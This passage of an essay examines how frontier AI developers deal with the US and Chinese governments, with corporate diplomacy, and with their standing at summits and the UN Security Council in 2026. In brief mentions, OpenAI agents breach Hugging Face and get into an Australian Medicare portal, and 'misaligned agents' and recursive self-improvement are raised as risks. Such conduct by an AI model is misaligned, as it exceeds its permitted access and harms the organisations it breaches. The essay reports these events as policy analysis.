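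Anthropic regained its market after making changes. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the US government earlier access to important models, staff to help test them, computing power and advance copies of its threat reports. Much of this extended earlier cooperation, so the order was not the only cause. Still, Anthropic better fits the description of an instrument than an agent here, because the department had never delegated anything to it. OpenAI complied that month with a request alone. It limited GPT-5.6 at first to partners whose names it had shared with the government, but objected that this should not become the long-term default (Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

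### Help that nobody ordered

American developers have also become more willing to work with their government without being forced to. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024. Meta opened its Llama models to US defence agencies that November, and Google dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Within hours of Trump's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. It tied these limits to existing law and policy. These companies look like partners of the government, since they were paid for their work or hoped to be.

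Bans on Chinese customers are better evidence of shared aims, because they cost the companies money. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its services in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from China and other unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore would lose access to Claude under this rule, even if all its staff were Singaporean. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data with the intelligence services. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. No American law is known to have required the ban. The ban also protected Anthropic against distillation by competitors, so patriotism may not be the whole explanation.

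At the G7 meeting in June 2026, Sam Altman said that OpenAI "will be governed by the laws of the United States". This is weak evidence of loyalty, because every American company has to obey American law, but it is still a useful warning to customers abroad.

European officials often cite the earlier case of Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft maintained that it had never stopped serving the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both statements could be true, since one official can lose an account while the institution keeps its contract. The public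 record doesn't make clear whether Microsoft or the court took the final step. Either way, Khan lost the account because of American sanctions. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product.

### Chinese developers and the party-state

The Chinese government has more ways to intervene in companies than the US government does. Any firm with at least three Communist Party members is supposed to have a party cell, and company law requires firms to support its activities. In 2021 a state investor linked to the internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat, an arrangement known as a golden share. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have had to undergo a security assessment, register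 their algorithms and uphold "core socialist values".

The existence of these powers doesn't show how often the state uses them. A party cell may influence a company's strategy or only organise study sessions, and outsiders can seldom tell which. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that Chinese technology policy swings between indulgence and sudden crackdowns because the leadership relies on agencies that are slow to report problems and then overreact. A Chinese company may also answer to a city that wants growth, a ministry that wants self-sufficiency and a regulator that wants control, and it can sometimes please one by acting against the wishes of another.

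Companies founded in China have tested the limits of state control. The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021 although the internet regulator had urged it to wait. Officials removed its apps from Chinese app stores within days, and a year later Didi left the exchange and paid a fine of about $1.2 billion. The founders of Manus, an AI agent, moved their company from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell it to Meta for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry opened a review, and in April 2026 the planning agency prohibited the sale and told the parties to undo it, even though the company had moved its headquarters out of China.

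The Chinese state has had less success making an inferior technology work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from Huawei, the national champion. Training kept failing even with Huawei's engineers on site, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. In September, the internet regulator told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Some companies that had planned to order tens of thousands reportedly told their suppliers to stop.

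China's best-known AI developers give away the weights of many of their models, and interests they share with the government explain this better than government instructions do. Beijing's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 promotes open-source AI, and foreign programmers who build on Qwen or DeepSeek extend Chinese influence. The companies lack the chips to serve the whole world from their own data centres, and free models attract engineers and attention. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that secrecy gives only a short-lived advantage with a technology this new. Alibaba released smaller models in 2025 but kept its largest, Qwen3-Max, closed, as a company would if it wanted to sell its best product.

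Openness also deprives Beijing of a power that Washington used in June 2026, because nobody in China can switch off a copy of DeepSeek running on a server in Nairobi. Beijing still has some influence through the weights themselves. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. The centre belongs to a rival government, but others have seen similar behaviour, and the American company Perplexity had already retrained one DeepSeek model to answer questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre.

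When a model's weights are open, a military's use of it is poor evidence that the developer acts for that military's government. Chinese army tenders mention DeepSeek, but researchers linked to the same army adapted Meta's Llama in 2024, and that does not show that Meta works for Beijing. An American official alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military. Willing support would be much stronger evidence, but the basis for the allegation is not public.

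### Who prevailed

The table lists disagreements where it is reasonably clear what each side wanted. It leaves out the case of the International Criminal Court's email because Microsoft's own preference is unknown. It includes Nvidia and Didi, which are not frontier developers, because they faced the same governments.

| Case | What the home state wanted | What the company wanted | Who prevailed |
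|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Continued help analysing drone footage (Project Maven) | To leave after staff protests | Google, but other contractors took over |
| Nvidia, 2025 | To block sales of its H20 chip to China | To sell it | Nvidia, after three months and a promise of 15% of the revenue |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Any lawful military use of Claude | Two exceptions | Neither fully: Anthropic kept its limits and lost the work |
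| Anthropic, June 2026 | No foreign access to Fable 5 | To keep selling it | The state, for 18 days |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | A restricted first release of GPT-5.6 | A wider one | The state, briefly |
| Didi, 2021–22 | A delay to its New York listing | To list at once | The state, after the listing |
| DeepSeek, 2025 | Training on Huawei's chips | Chips that worked | DeepSeek, as reported |
| Chinese technology companies, 2025 | No purchases of a new Nvidia chip | To buy it | The state, as reported |
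| Manus, 2026 | No sale to Meta | To sell | The state, on paper at least |

Governments did best when they wanted to stop something. They prevailed in five of the six such cases, and in the sixth Nvidia persuaded the president to change his mind. In the other three cases, the government wanted a company to do something and did not get it from that company. In the table, this difference matters more than whether the home state was the United States or China. A company's refusal can still achieve little, because a government that wants something done can turn to another company. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it could buy from OpenAI, xAI and Google.

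Nine cases is a small sample, and it includes only cases that became public, which biases it towards open defiance. Quiet compliance often goes unreported, especially in China, where journalists have less freedom. Such a list can also miss compliance in the United States. In 2007 Yahoo refused to hand over foreign users' communications without individual warrants and fought the order in a secret court. It lost in 2008, after the government had asked for fines of $250,000 a day, and it complied. The government did not release the main court records until 2014.

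## What company diplomacy has achieved

A company that has to obey its home state can still try to influence agreements between states. Corporate diplomacy here means a company's dealings with governments over international rules or relations between states. It excludes selling chatbot licences to a ministry and lobbying Congress over an American law. Companies pursue the subjects that matter to their business. Digital Watch's *Tech Diplomacy*, by Jovan Kurbalija and Pavlina Ittelson, lists data protection as Meta's main concern and cybersecurity as Microsoft's.

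One test of company diplomacy is whether a state adopted a rule that it would not otherwise have adopted. Companies have passed this test at least once. In 1986 about a dozen American companies, including Pfizer and IBM, formed a committee to bring patents and copyright into world trade talks. Susan Sell's *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) describes how they supplied much of the substance of the intellectual-property agreement that took effect with the World Trade Organization in 1995. Many developing countries had opposed such rules but accepted them as part of a wider trade bargain. The companies had an unusual advantage because the US government pressed their case and could threaten trade sanctions.

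### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made the best-known attempt at diplomacy by a technology company in February 2017. In Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention*, he called for a treaty that would commit governments to "protecting civilians from nation-state attacks in times of peace". MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* opens with his list of requirements. States would not target technology companies or the rest of the private sector, would report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them, and would show restraint in developing cyberweapons. An independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence of who was responsible. Companies would act as a neutral "digital Switzerland", helping victims in every country and never assisting attackers.

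Three months later the WannaCry malware disrupted British hospitals and many other organisations. It used a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. The attack strengthened Smith's argument, but it also showed that the treaty would be hard to get, because the states that would have had to give up their stocks of software flaws were the ones that found them most useful.

In April, after the G7 countries issued a declaration on responsible state behaviour in cyberspace, Smith (2017) wrote that a consensus was forming around his ideas. But in June a UN group of government experts failed to agree on a report, partly because some members refused to affirm that the law of self-defence and armed conflict applied to cyber operations. The United States and its allies preferred voluntary norms and existing law to a new treaty, which they feared Russia and China would use to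 justify controlling information. No major cyber power sponsored Smith's convention, and no treaty followed.

A legal commentary, *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, had predicted that the "digital Switzerland" was the part of Microsoft's proposal most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards for themselves faster than states can. In April 2018, Microsoft and 33 other companies launched the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (Global Partners Digital's *Microsoft's Tech Accord*). According to War on the Rocks, the accord partly answered critics of two earlier Microsoft papers, who had asked why the company was lecturing states rather than industry and why it was acting alone. By June, 45 companies had signed, including Facebook but not Apple, Amazon or Google (Digital Watch's *Industry cyber norms*).

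The Accord promised less than Smith had proposed. In November 2017 he wanted companies to pledge that they would "not help any government attack anyone anywhere" (quoted in CyberScoop, 2017). The Accord's signatories refused only to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", which leaves room for work on military targets. In a survey of efforts to create cyber norms, Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020) class the Accord as an industry process, in which companies identify norms for companies. It is therefore not a rule that a state adopted.

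### The Paris Call of 2018 and the United Nations

More than 50 governments and several hundred companies and other organisations endorsed the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Macron launched in November 2018 with Microsoft's active support. Its nine principles include protecting elections from interference and stopping companies from "hacking back" at their attackers. A press report reposted by Strategic Study India (2018) remarked that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sounded more like a lawmaker than an executive. But the Call created no legal duties and no body to check compliance. France had already opposed hacking back, so the Call did not change its policy on that point. The United States joined only in 2021, and Russia and China did not sign.

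Scholars often call Microsoft a *norm entrepreneur*, a term that Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink used in 1998 for someone who persuades states to accept a new standard of behaviour. In their account, a norm begins to spread by itself once enough states have adopted it, including those whose cooperation matters most. Research on Microsoft provides much better evidence of its campaigning than of any effect on states. UN experts had agreed on eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace in 2015, two years before Smith's speech, and UN members reaffirmed the same eleven in 2021. Companies may have influence that would not show up as a new rule. Liebetrau and Monsees (2023), in *Assembling Publics*, look for it in the growing part that large technology companies play in disputes over public matters.

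The most plausible effect of company diplomacy at the UN is small. The 2021 reports extended the protection of critical infrastructure to systems essential to the internet's general availability. The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which Microsoft helped to fund, had campaigned to protect this "public core". But Dutch researchers had proposed the idea first, and the Dutch government also funded the commission and promoted its work. Microsoft probably helped the idea gain acceptance, but the Dutch might well have succeeded without the company.

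Companies also failed to stop the UN convention on cybercrime, which Russia proposed. The Tech Accord's signatories opposed it because they thought it would expand surveillance and endanger security researchers, but the General Assembly adopted it in December 2024.

### An ambassador to Silicon Valley

Denmark responded to the companies' diplomacy in 2017 by appointing Casper Klynge as the first ambassador to the technology industry, with an office in Silicon Valley. The foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, compared the largest companies to a new kind of nation. Other governments appointed digital or technology envoys, and the EU opened an office in San Francisco in 2022.

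An ambassador can give a small country earlier warning of what companies plan and a person to call in a crisis. Denmark's appointment of Klynge is good evidence that its government thought the companies important, but not that it saw them as sovereign, since governments also send ambassadors to international organisations. The appointment did not commit the companies to anything. In 2020 Klynge left the post to lead Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. The move is little evidence of how he behaved as ambassador, but it shows that companies can hire the people governments train to deal with them.

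### Partnerships with governments

AI developers now negotiate with governments over countries' access to computing power and AI services. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and finance start-ups. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The company presented the scheme as a way to spread "democratic AI" and coordinated it with the US government. OpenAI later hired George Osborne, a former British chancellor, to lead the scheme.

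These agreements are partly sales, but they also affect relations between states, because American officials decide which countries may receive the chips. The table compares the published terms of two agreements, the Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the British government.

| | Stargate UAE, May 2025 | UK memorandum, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
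| What the company offers | A 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, run by OpenAI and Oracle | To explore investing in infrastructure, expand its London office and share technical information with the AI Security Institute |
| What the state or its partner offers | The Emirati company G42 builds the site; the UAE promotes ChatGPT nationwide and invests in American data centres | To explore uses of AI in public services and sites for data centres |
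| What binds | Commercial contracts that are not public, and US export licences | Nothing in law |
| Early results | US approval in November 2025 for G42 to buy advanced chips; first 200 megawatts planned for 2026 | ChatGPT for 2,500 justice ministry staff, under a separate agreement |

The British memorandum has a weak record on infrastructure. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025, starting with up to 8,000 advanced chips, but paused it in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation. Because the memorandum was not binding, the government had no claim against the company. Anthropic signed a similar memorandum in February 2025 that also provided for work with the AI Security Institute, but the company still withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute's tests in September 2026.

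Neither British memorandum produced a new rule, though they may have made one seem less urgent. The Labour party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but two years later the government had not introduced a bill. Fladgate reports that in September a parliamentary committee asked for a law to put the institute on a statutory footing. A company that wants no rule can count such a delay as a success, but a test based on adopted rules will miss it. British ministers had other reasons to wait, however, including the Trump administration's dislike of AI regulation abroad.

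The Emirati project involved a bigger change in policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries, including the UAE, could buy. The Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and two days later it and the UAE unveiled the campus that would house Stargate UAE. Nvidia and Oracle had campaigned against the rule, so among the AI partnerships this is the strongest case for companies having influenced a state's international policy. It is still doubtful whether they caused the change, because the new administration already wanted to sell American technology abroad and the UAE had promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The partnerships also make the host states more dependent on American suppliers, which may matter more in the long run than any of the agreed terms.

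### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Anthropic's head went beyond bargaining with individual governments. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that the industry slow the improvement of its models, for two reasons. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*, and the Hugging Face breach showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do with greater abilities. He set out three steps:

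1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, examine how it trains models and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

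Anthropic adopted the first step at once, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, and Musk suggested that competitors test one another's models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, who have a legal right to be there, the evaluators depend on each company's consent.

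Several American legislators thought the plan too weak. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI and criminal liability for developers, and Representative Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, was more receptive and said she would invite the leading developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts. Such an invitation is a sign that the companies influence the agenda, though it does not establish any rules.

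The first step has the closest counterpart in later policy. The White House Accord, signed less than three weeks after the essay, also provides for an outside auditor or evaluator, and Amodei later described its steps as similar to his own. But an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the Accord, and would see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access. Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted most of the Accord, had disagreed with Amodei about the need for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay may have put outside evaluation on the agenda, but the Accord is a voluntary promise by companies.

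The second step needed relief from antitrust law, which American officials declined to give. On the third step, the White House and Beijing agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei's essay probably did not cause this agreement, since the two governments had already held talks on AI in 2024 and state visits take months to prepare.

Amodei's proposal also gave China reasons for suspicion. He wanted a pace that would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and he supported restrictions on chip exports to China. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China voiced concern that the American calls were a coordinated effort to stop it catching up. Amodei can reply that a slowdown by democratic countries alone would hand the lead to an authoritarian state, which makes sense from an American perspective but gives China little reason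 to join.

### OpenAI's request to Washington

OpenAI published its own plan, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, on 21 September. The company wanted the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier AI, and warned that the alternative was a "fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" (Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*). The standards would include common measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, rules on when humans must review automated research, and shared severity levels for incidents. Existing AI safety institutes, including those in Britain, Japan and Kenya, would help develop them. Each government would decide whether to write them into law (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026)).

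OpenAI said the international standards would not amount to licensing or compulsory review before release (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*). Less than two weeks earlier, it had asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including evaluation before deployment, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. The two positions are compatible, since countries can share standards and still legislate separately. They would also suit OpenAI commercially, because it would face one demanding regulator in its home country and not have to seek approval in dozens of others.

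The Norwegian and Finnish leaders published their call for mandatory testing on the same day as OpenAI's plan, so they cannot have been responding to it. In November the signatories of the Paris Call of 2026 agreed to work on a common evaluation framework, which resembles part of OpenAI's plan. But the United States, which OpenAI had wanted to take the lead, did not sign. By then, American officials were also working on standards for reporting incidents. OpenAI's proposal may have given them a model, but Anthropic's disclosures in October had independently shown the need for such standards.

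### What a future law would show

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a requirement to pace the frontier. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself.

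Congress may well pass some of this after January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, but it would still be hard to credit Amodei, because legislators have their own reasons to require risk assessments and audits. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill on frontier models in June, three months before the first essay. Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 (Tam, *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*). A legal duty to admit resident evaluators, or a speed limit on AI that builds AI, would be much better evidence of a company's influence, because these ideas are more distinctively Amodei's. On 1 December,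 Lau, Frame and colleagues still considered it unclear what form congressional action would take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

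## What standing companies have at summits and the United Nations

A state that wants a treaty can put a draft before the United Nations. Anthropic has no such right, so Amodei could only publish his essay and hope that governments would take it up. But eleven days later he was speaking to the UN Security Council by video link, because France had invited him. A company's standing is the part that an international body or meeting lets it play, and it comes in five degrees:

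- A company *invited to speak* gives its view on one occasion, if the host wants to hear it.
- A company that officials *consult* has a regular channel for its views.
- A *signatory* puts its name to the text.
- A *voter* helps decide whether the text is adopted.
- A *bound* party has duties under the text that someone can enforce.

An international agreement can lead to legal duties for companies that never signed it, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for chemical companies. Signing an agreement doesn't always create such duties. The companies that signed the Paris Call of 2026 took on none that a court would enforce.

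### What international law allows

Only states and international organisations can make treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) covers agreements between states, and a 1986 convention adds international organisations but not companies. The International Court of Justice had already rejected Britain's argument in 1952 that Iran's concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was also a treaty between the two countries. The court held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

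International law seldom binds companies except through national laws. Deep-sea mining is an exception, because the International Seabed Authority signs exploration contracts directly with companies sponsored by a member state. Companies have had more success in gaining rights under international law. Many investment treaties let a foreign investor sue a government before arbitrators. Philip Morris brought such a case over Uruguay's rules on cigarette packets and lost in 2016.

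### How other bodies treat business

The UN Charter allows the Economic and Social Council to consult non-governmental organisations. Only non-profit bodies can hold consultative status, so Microsoft cannot apply, but a non-profit association of companies can. The International Chamber of Commerce has had this status since 1946, and in 2016 the General Assembly also made it an observer. The Chamber can attend meetings, speak and circulate papers, but it cannot vote. It has to represent banks and shipping lines as well as software companies. The Frontier Model Forum could seek its own consultative status, but it would first need the approval of a committee of 19 states.

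The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, admits companies directly. For an annual fee, they can join its sectors for radio, technical standards and development, where they propose and help draft standards. Only states vote on the ITU's treaties and elect its leaders. A company normally needs its home state's consent to join, so governments still control access, as Daugirdas would expect.

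Business has a vote at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each member state sends four delegates to the annual conference, two from the government and one each from employers and workers, and they vote individually. A new labour convention needs a two-thirds majority, so if everyone votes, employers can block one with the support of just over one in six government delegates. Employers also have influence over existing conventions. In 2012 the employers' group disputed whether one protected the right to strike, and the committee that reviews states' compliance examined no individual cases that year. However, employers' delegates represent national business organisations, not single companies, and a convention binds only the states that ratify it.

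Governments took the opposite approach to tobacco. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, adopted in 2003, requires states to protect their health policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Internal documents released through American lawsuits had revealed a long campaign by cigarette makers to undermine the organisation's work. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to deal with the industry only as far as regulation requires, to do so openly, and to reject non-binding agreements with it. Under the same guidelines, governments could not have asked AI developers for most of the voluntary codes.

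| Degree of standing | Where companies have it | Frontier AI developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited to speak | Wherever a host or chair invites them | AI summits, the G7, the Security Council |
| Consulted | Through associations at the UN, directly at the ITU | The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
| Signing | Political declarations, but not treaties | The Seoul commitments, the Paris Call of 2026 |
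| Voting | Through employers' organisations at the ILO | No AI body gives them a vote |
| Being bound | Through national law; by contract in seabed mining | Through national and EU law |

### From Bletchley to Évian

Companies have attended all four main AI summits. At Bletchley in November 2023, only governments signed the declaration, but on the second day a smaller group of governments met the leading developers and agreed on a plan for testing models before release. China, which had signed the declaration, was not in that group. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the people most affected by AI.

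In Seoul the following May, industry leaders joined the heads of government in a video session, and the companies signed a separate text from the governments' declaration. About 60 countries signed the main statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, while company heads spoke but signed nothing comparable. In New Delhi a year later, states and companies again had separate texts. States and companies both signed the Paris Call of 2026, which was new for AI summits, though both had also signed the Paris Call of 2018 on cyberspace.

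At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, company heads, including Sam Altman, discussed AI with heads of government. No rule entitled them to attend. The G7 has no charter, and the host country chooses the guests, so the next host can leave the companies out. The text of the 2026 Paris Call published by the Élysée nevertheless lists Évian among the efforts that prepared the ground for cooperation.

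Company heads can achieve more through informal access than through a seat at a summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) names Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Bezos among the guests at the White House dinner for President Xi on 24 September. The White House Accord grew out of that dinner within days, faster than any summit speech by a company head is known to have produced a text.

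### The Security Council briefing

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2026 and used it to convene a ministerial meeting on the 23rd. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Four people briefed the members. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, was due to speak first, followed by Altman in the chamber and then Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face by video (*AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

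They almost certainly spoke under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure. Press accounts don't name the rule, but no other fits. Rule 37 is for states outside the Council, while rule 39 lets the Council invite "members of the Secretariat or other persons" to supply information or give other assistance, according to the United Nations guide to Council practice. An invited speaker has no vote and no right to be invited again. The rule is also used for senior officials such as António Costa, the president of the European Council, who spoke under it in a debate on AI in September 2025, according to the United Nations.

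People from AI companies had spoken to the Council before. Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of two outside experts at its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, where the chair also invoked rule 39 (Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke in December 2024. In September 2025 the outside experts were two academics, Bengio and Yejin Choi of Stanford (United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*), but a year later three of the four briefers ran companies.

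LeCun's briefing shows how hard it is to separate expertise from advocacy. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), he explained how developers train and adapt models, then praised Meta's leading role in free, open-source models, reported 650 million downloads of its Llama family, and asked governments to unify their rules so as not to hinder such models. He also said he saw no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. In 2026 Amodei told the same body that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. AI had changed a great deal in the 21 months between their statements, but each man's advice also fitted his company's strategy.

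Altman asked for common standards, incident reporting and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI's plan had made similar requests for standards and incident reporting two days earlier. Amodei called first for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models. Neither asked for a formal role for companies. Altman argued that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and should go through governments accountable to their people (The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*).

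Several governments welcomed the warnings but wanted to make the decisions themselves. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not "outsource to private companies" their duty to protect people, though he also wanted to work with industry (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Russia's deputy representative insisted that any dialogue be intergovernmental, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, objected to global governance of AI altogether.

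The Council is not known to have adopted any proposals from its briefers, who have included company heads. When Latvia took over the presidency in November, its ambassador said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and that this task belonged to the General Assembly (Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*). She had scheduled further briefings from the technology sector for a 24 November debate on conflict resolution and new technology.

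### The UN's own AI bodies

In 2025 the General Assembly created two AI bodies, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel. The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. In the Global Digital Compact, UN members had agreed to involve both governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which include companies, universities and campaign groups. These stakeholders have a consultative role. They can contribute to the discussion, but only governments negotiate any common positions, and the Dialogue does not adopt binding rules.

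The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

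Under the founding resolution, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but they do not have to give up their jobs. Joëlle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, are members. Companies were more prominent on the panel's predecessor, an advisory body that the secretary-general appointed in 2023. The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* reports that the body's 39 members included technology executives, and one of its two chairs was James Manyika of Google.

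Members can also have interests that do not come from a company. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit working on AI that is safe by design, and in September he asked the Security Council for international agreements to promote such designs. His advice may well be right, but the disclosure rule is as useful in his case as in Barral's.

The Panel has been willing to examine the leading developers. In September, as the General Assembly opened, it published an account of the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. But it depends on companies for information. Its job is to synthesise existing research, and it has no power to demand data, so its evidence on the most capable models is mostly limited to what the developers, or the few evaluators they give access, choose to publish. An employee of a developer might notice what is missing but would often be bound by confidentiality.

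### Knowledge, compliance and a place in the room

Companies' knowledge is the best argument for letting them in. Delangue told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to respond to the attack because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026)). Governments benefited from hearing that safeguards meant to stop attackers had apparently hindered a defender, and few diplomats could have reported this first-hand. Delangue also concluded that the world needs open-source AI to defend itself, a view that suits a company that hosts open models. The UN has few ways to gather such information independently. Chatham House finds that the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and that spending cuts are widening the gap.

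Supporters of inclusion also expect companies to comply more readily with rules they helped shape. The chemical industry's advice to the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent. The AI industry's record is less encouraging, since Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice.

One argument against including companies is that they can use their access to influence how governments understand the problem. Chatham House points out that they also have commercial reasons to resist transparency requirements and outside verification. Bengio warned the Council not to accept the companies' claim "that they are trapped in a race", and attributed the race to their own choices (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*). Apart from him, the members heard only from three company heads.

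Others with a stake had no comparable role. Australia, where an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare statistics portal in June, is not a member of the Council, and no report lists it among the speakers. None of the four briefers spoke for workers, users or patients. The Council can invite such people, and its November programme provided for civil-society briefers on Syria and South Sudan.

Tobacco is a poor model for a complete ban on AI developers' involvement. Governments want people to smoke less, so they can do without the tobacco industry's cooperation, but most governments want people to use AI more and need developers' help to test it. Two parts of the tobacco guidelines would still work well for AI. Officials could publish all their contacts with developers and keep developers out of the room when states agree on a text.

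The arguments for including companies support some degrees of standing but not others. The companies' knowledge is a reason to invite and consult them, but a government can learn what a developer knows without letting it sign or vote. The reason to let companies sign is that regulators and customers can cite the public promise if a company breaks it. Neither argument supports a vote. The ILO balances employers' votes with an equal number for workers, but nobody has worked out who would hold the balancing votes in an AI body.

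Organisers who mainly want information could also invite engineers instead of chief executives. A chief executive who gives a prepared speech to the Security Council will probably repeat what the company has already published, but engineers who investigated an incident could answer the members' questions.

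## Whether rules written by companies can be legitimate

AI developers have no vote in any international AI body, but they write rules that apply almost everywhere their products are used. In January 2024, at the start of a year in which dozens of countries held national elections, OpenAI banned customers from using its models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying. The ban may well have been wise, but OpenAI needed no approval from any parliament or election commission to impose it and would need none to lift it. Whether people ought to accept such a rule depends partly on the standard of legitimacy one applies.

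### Standards for rules without voters

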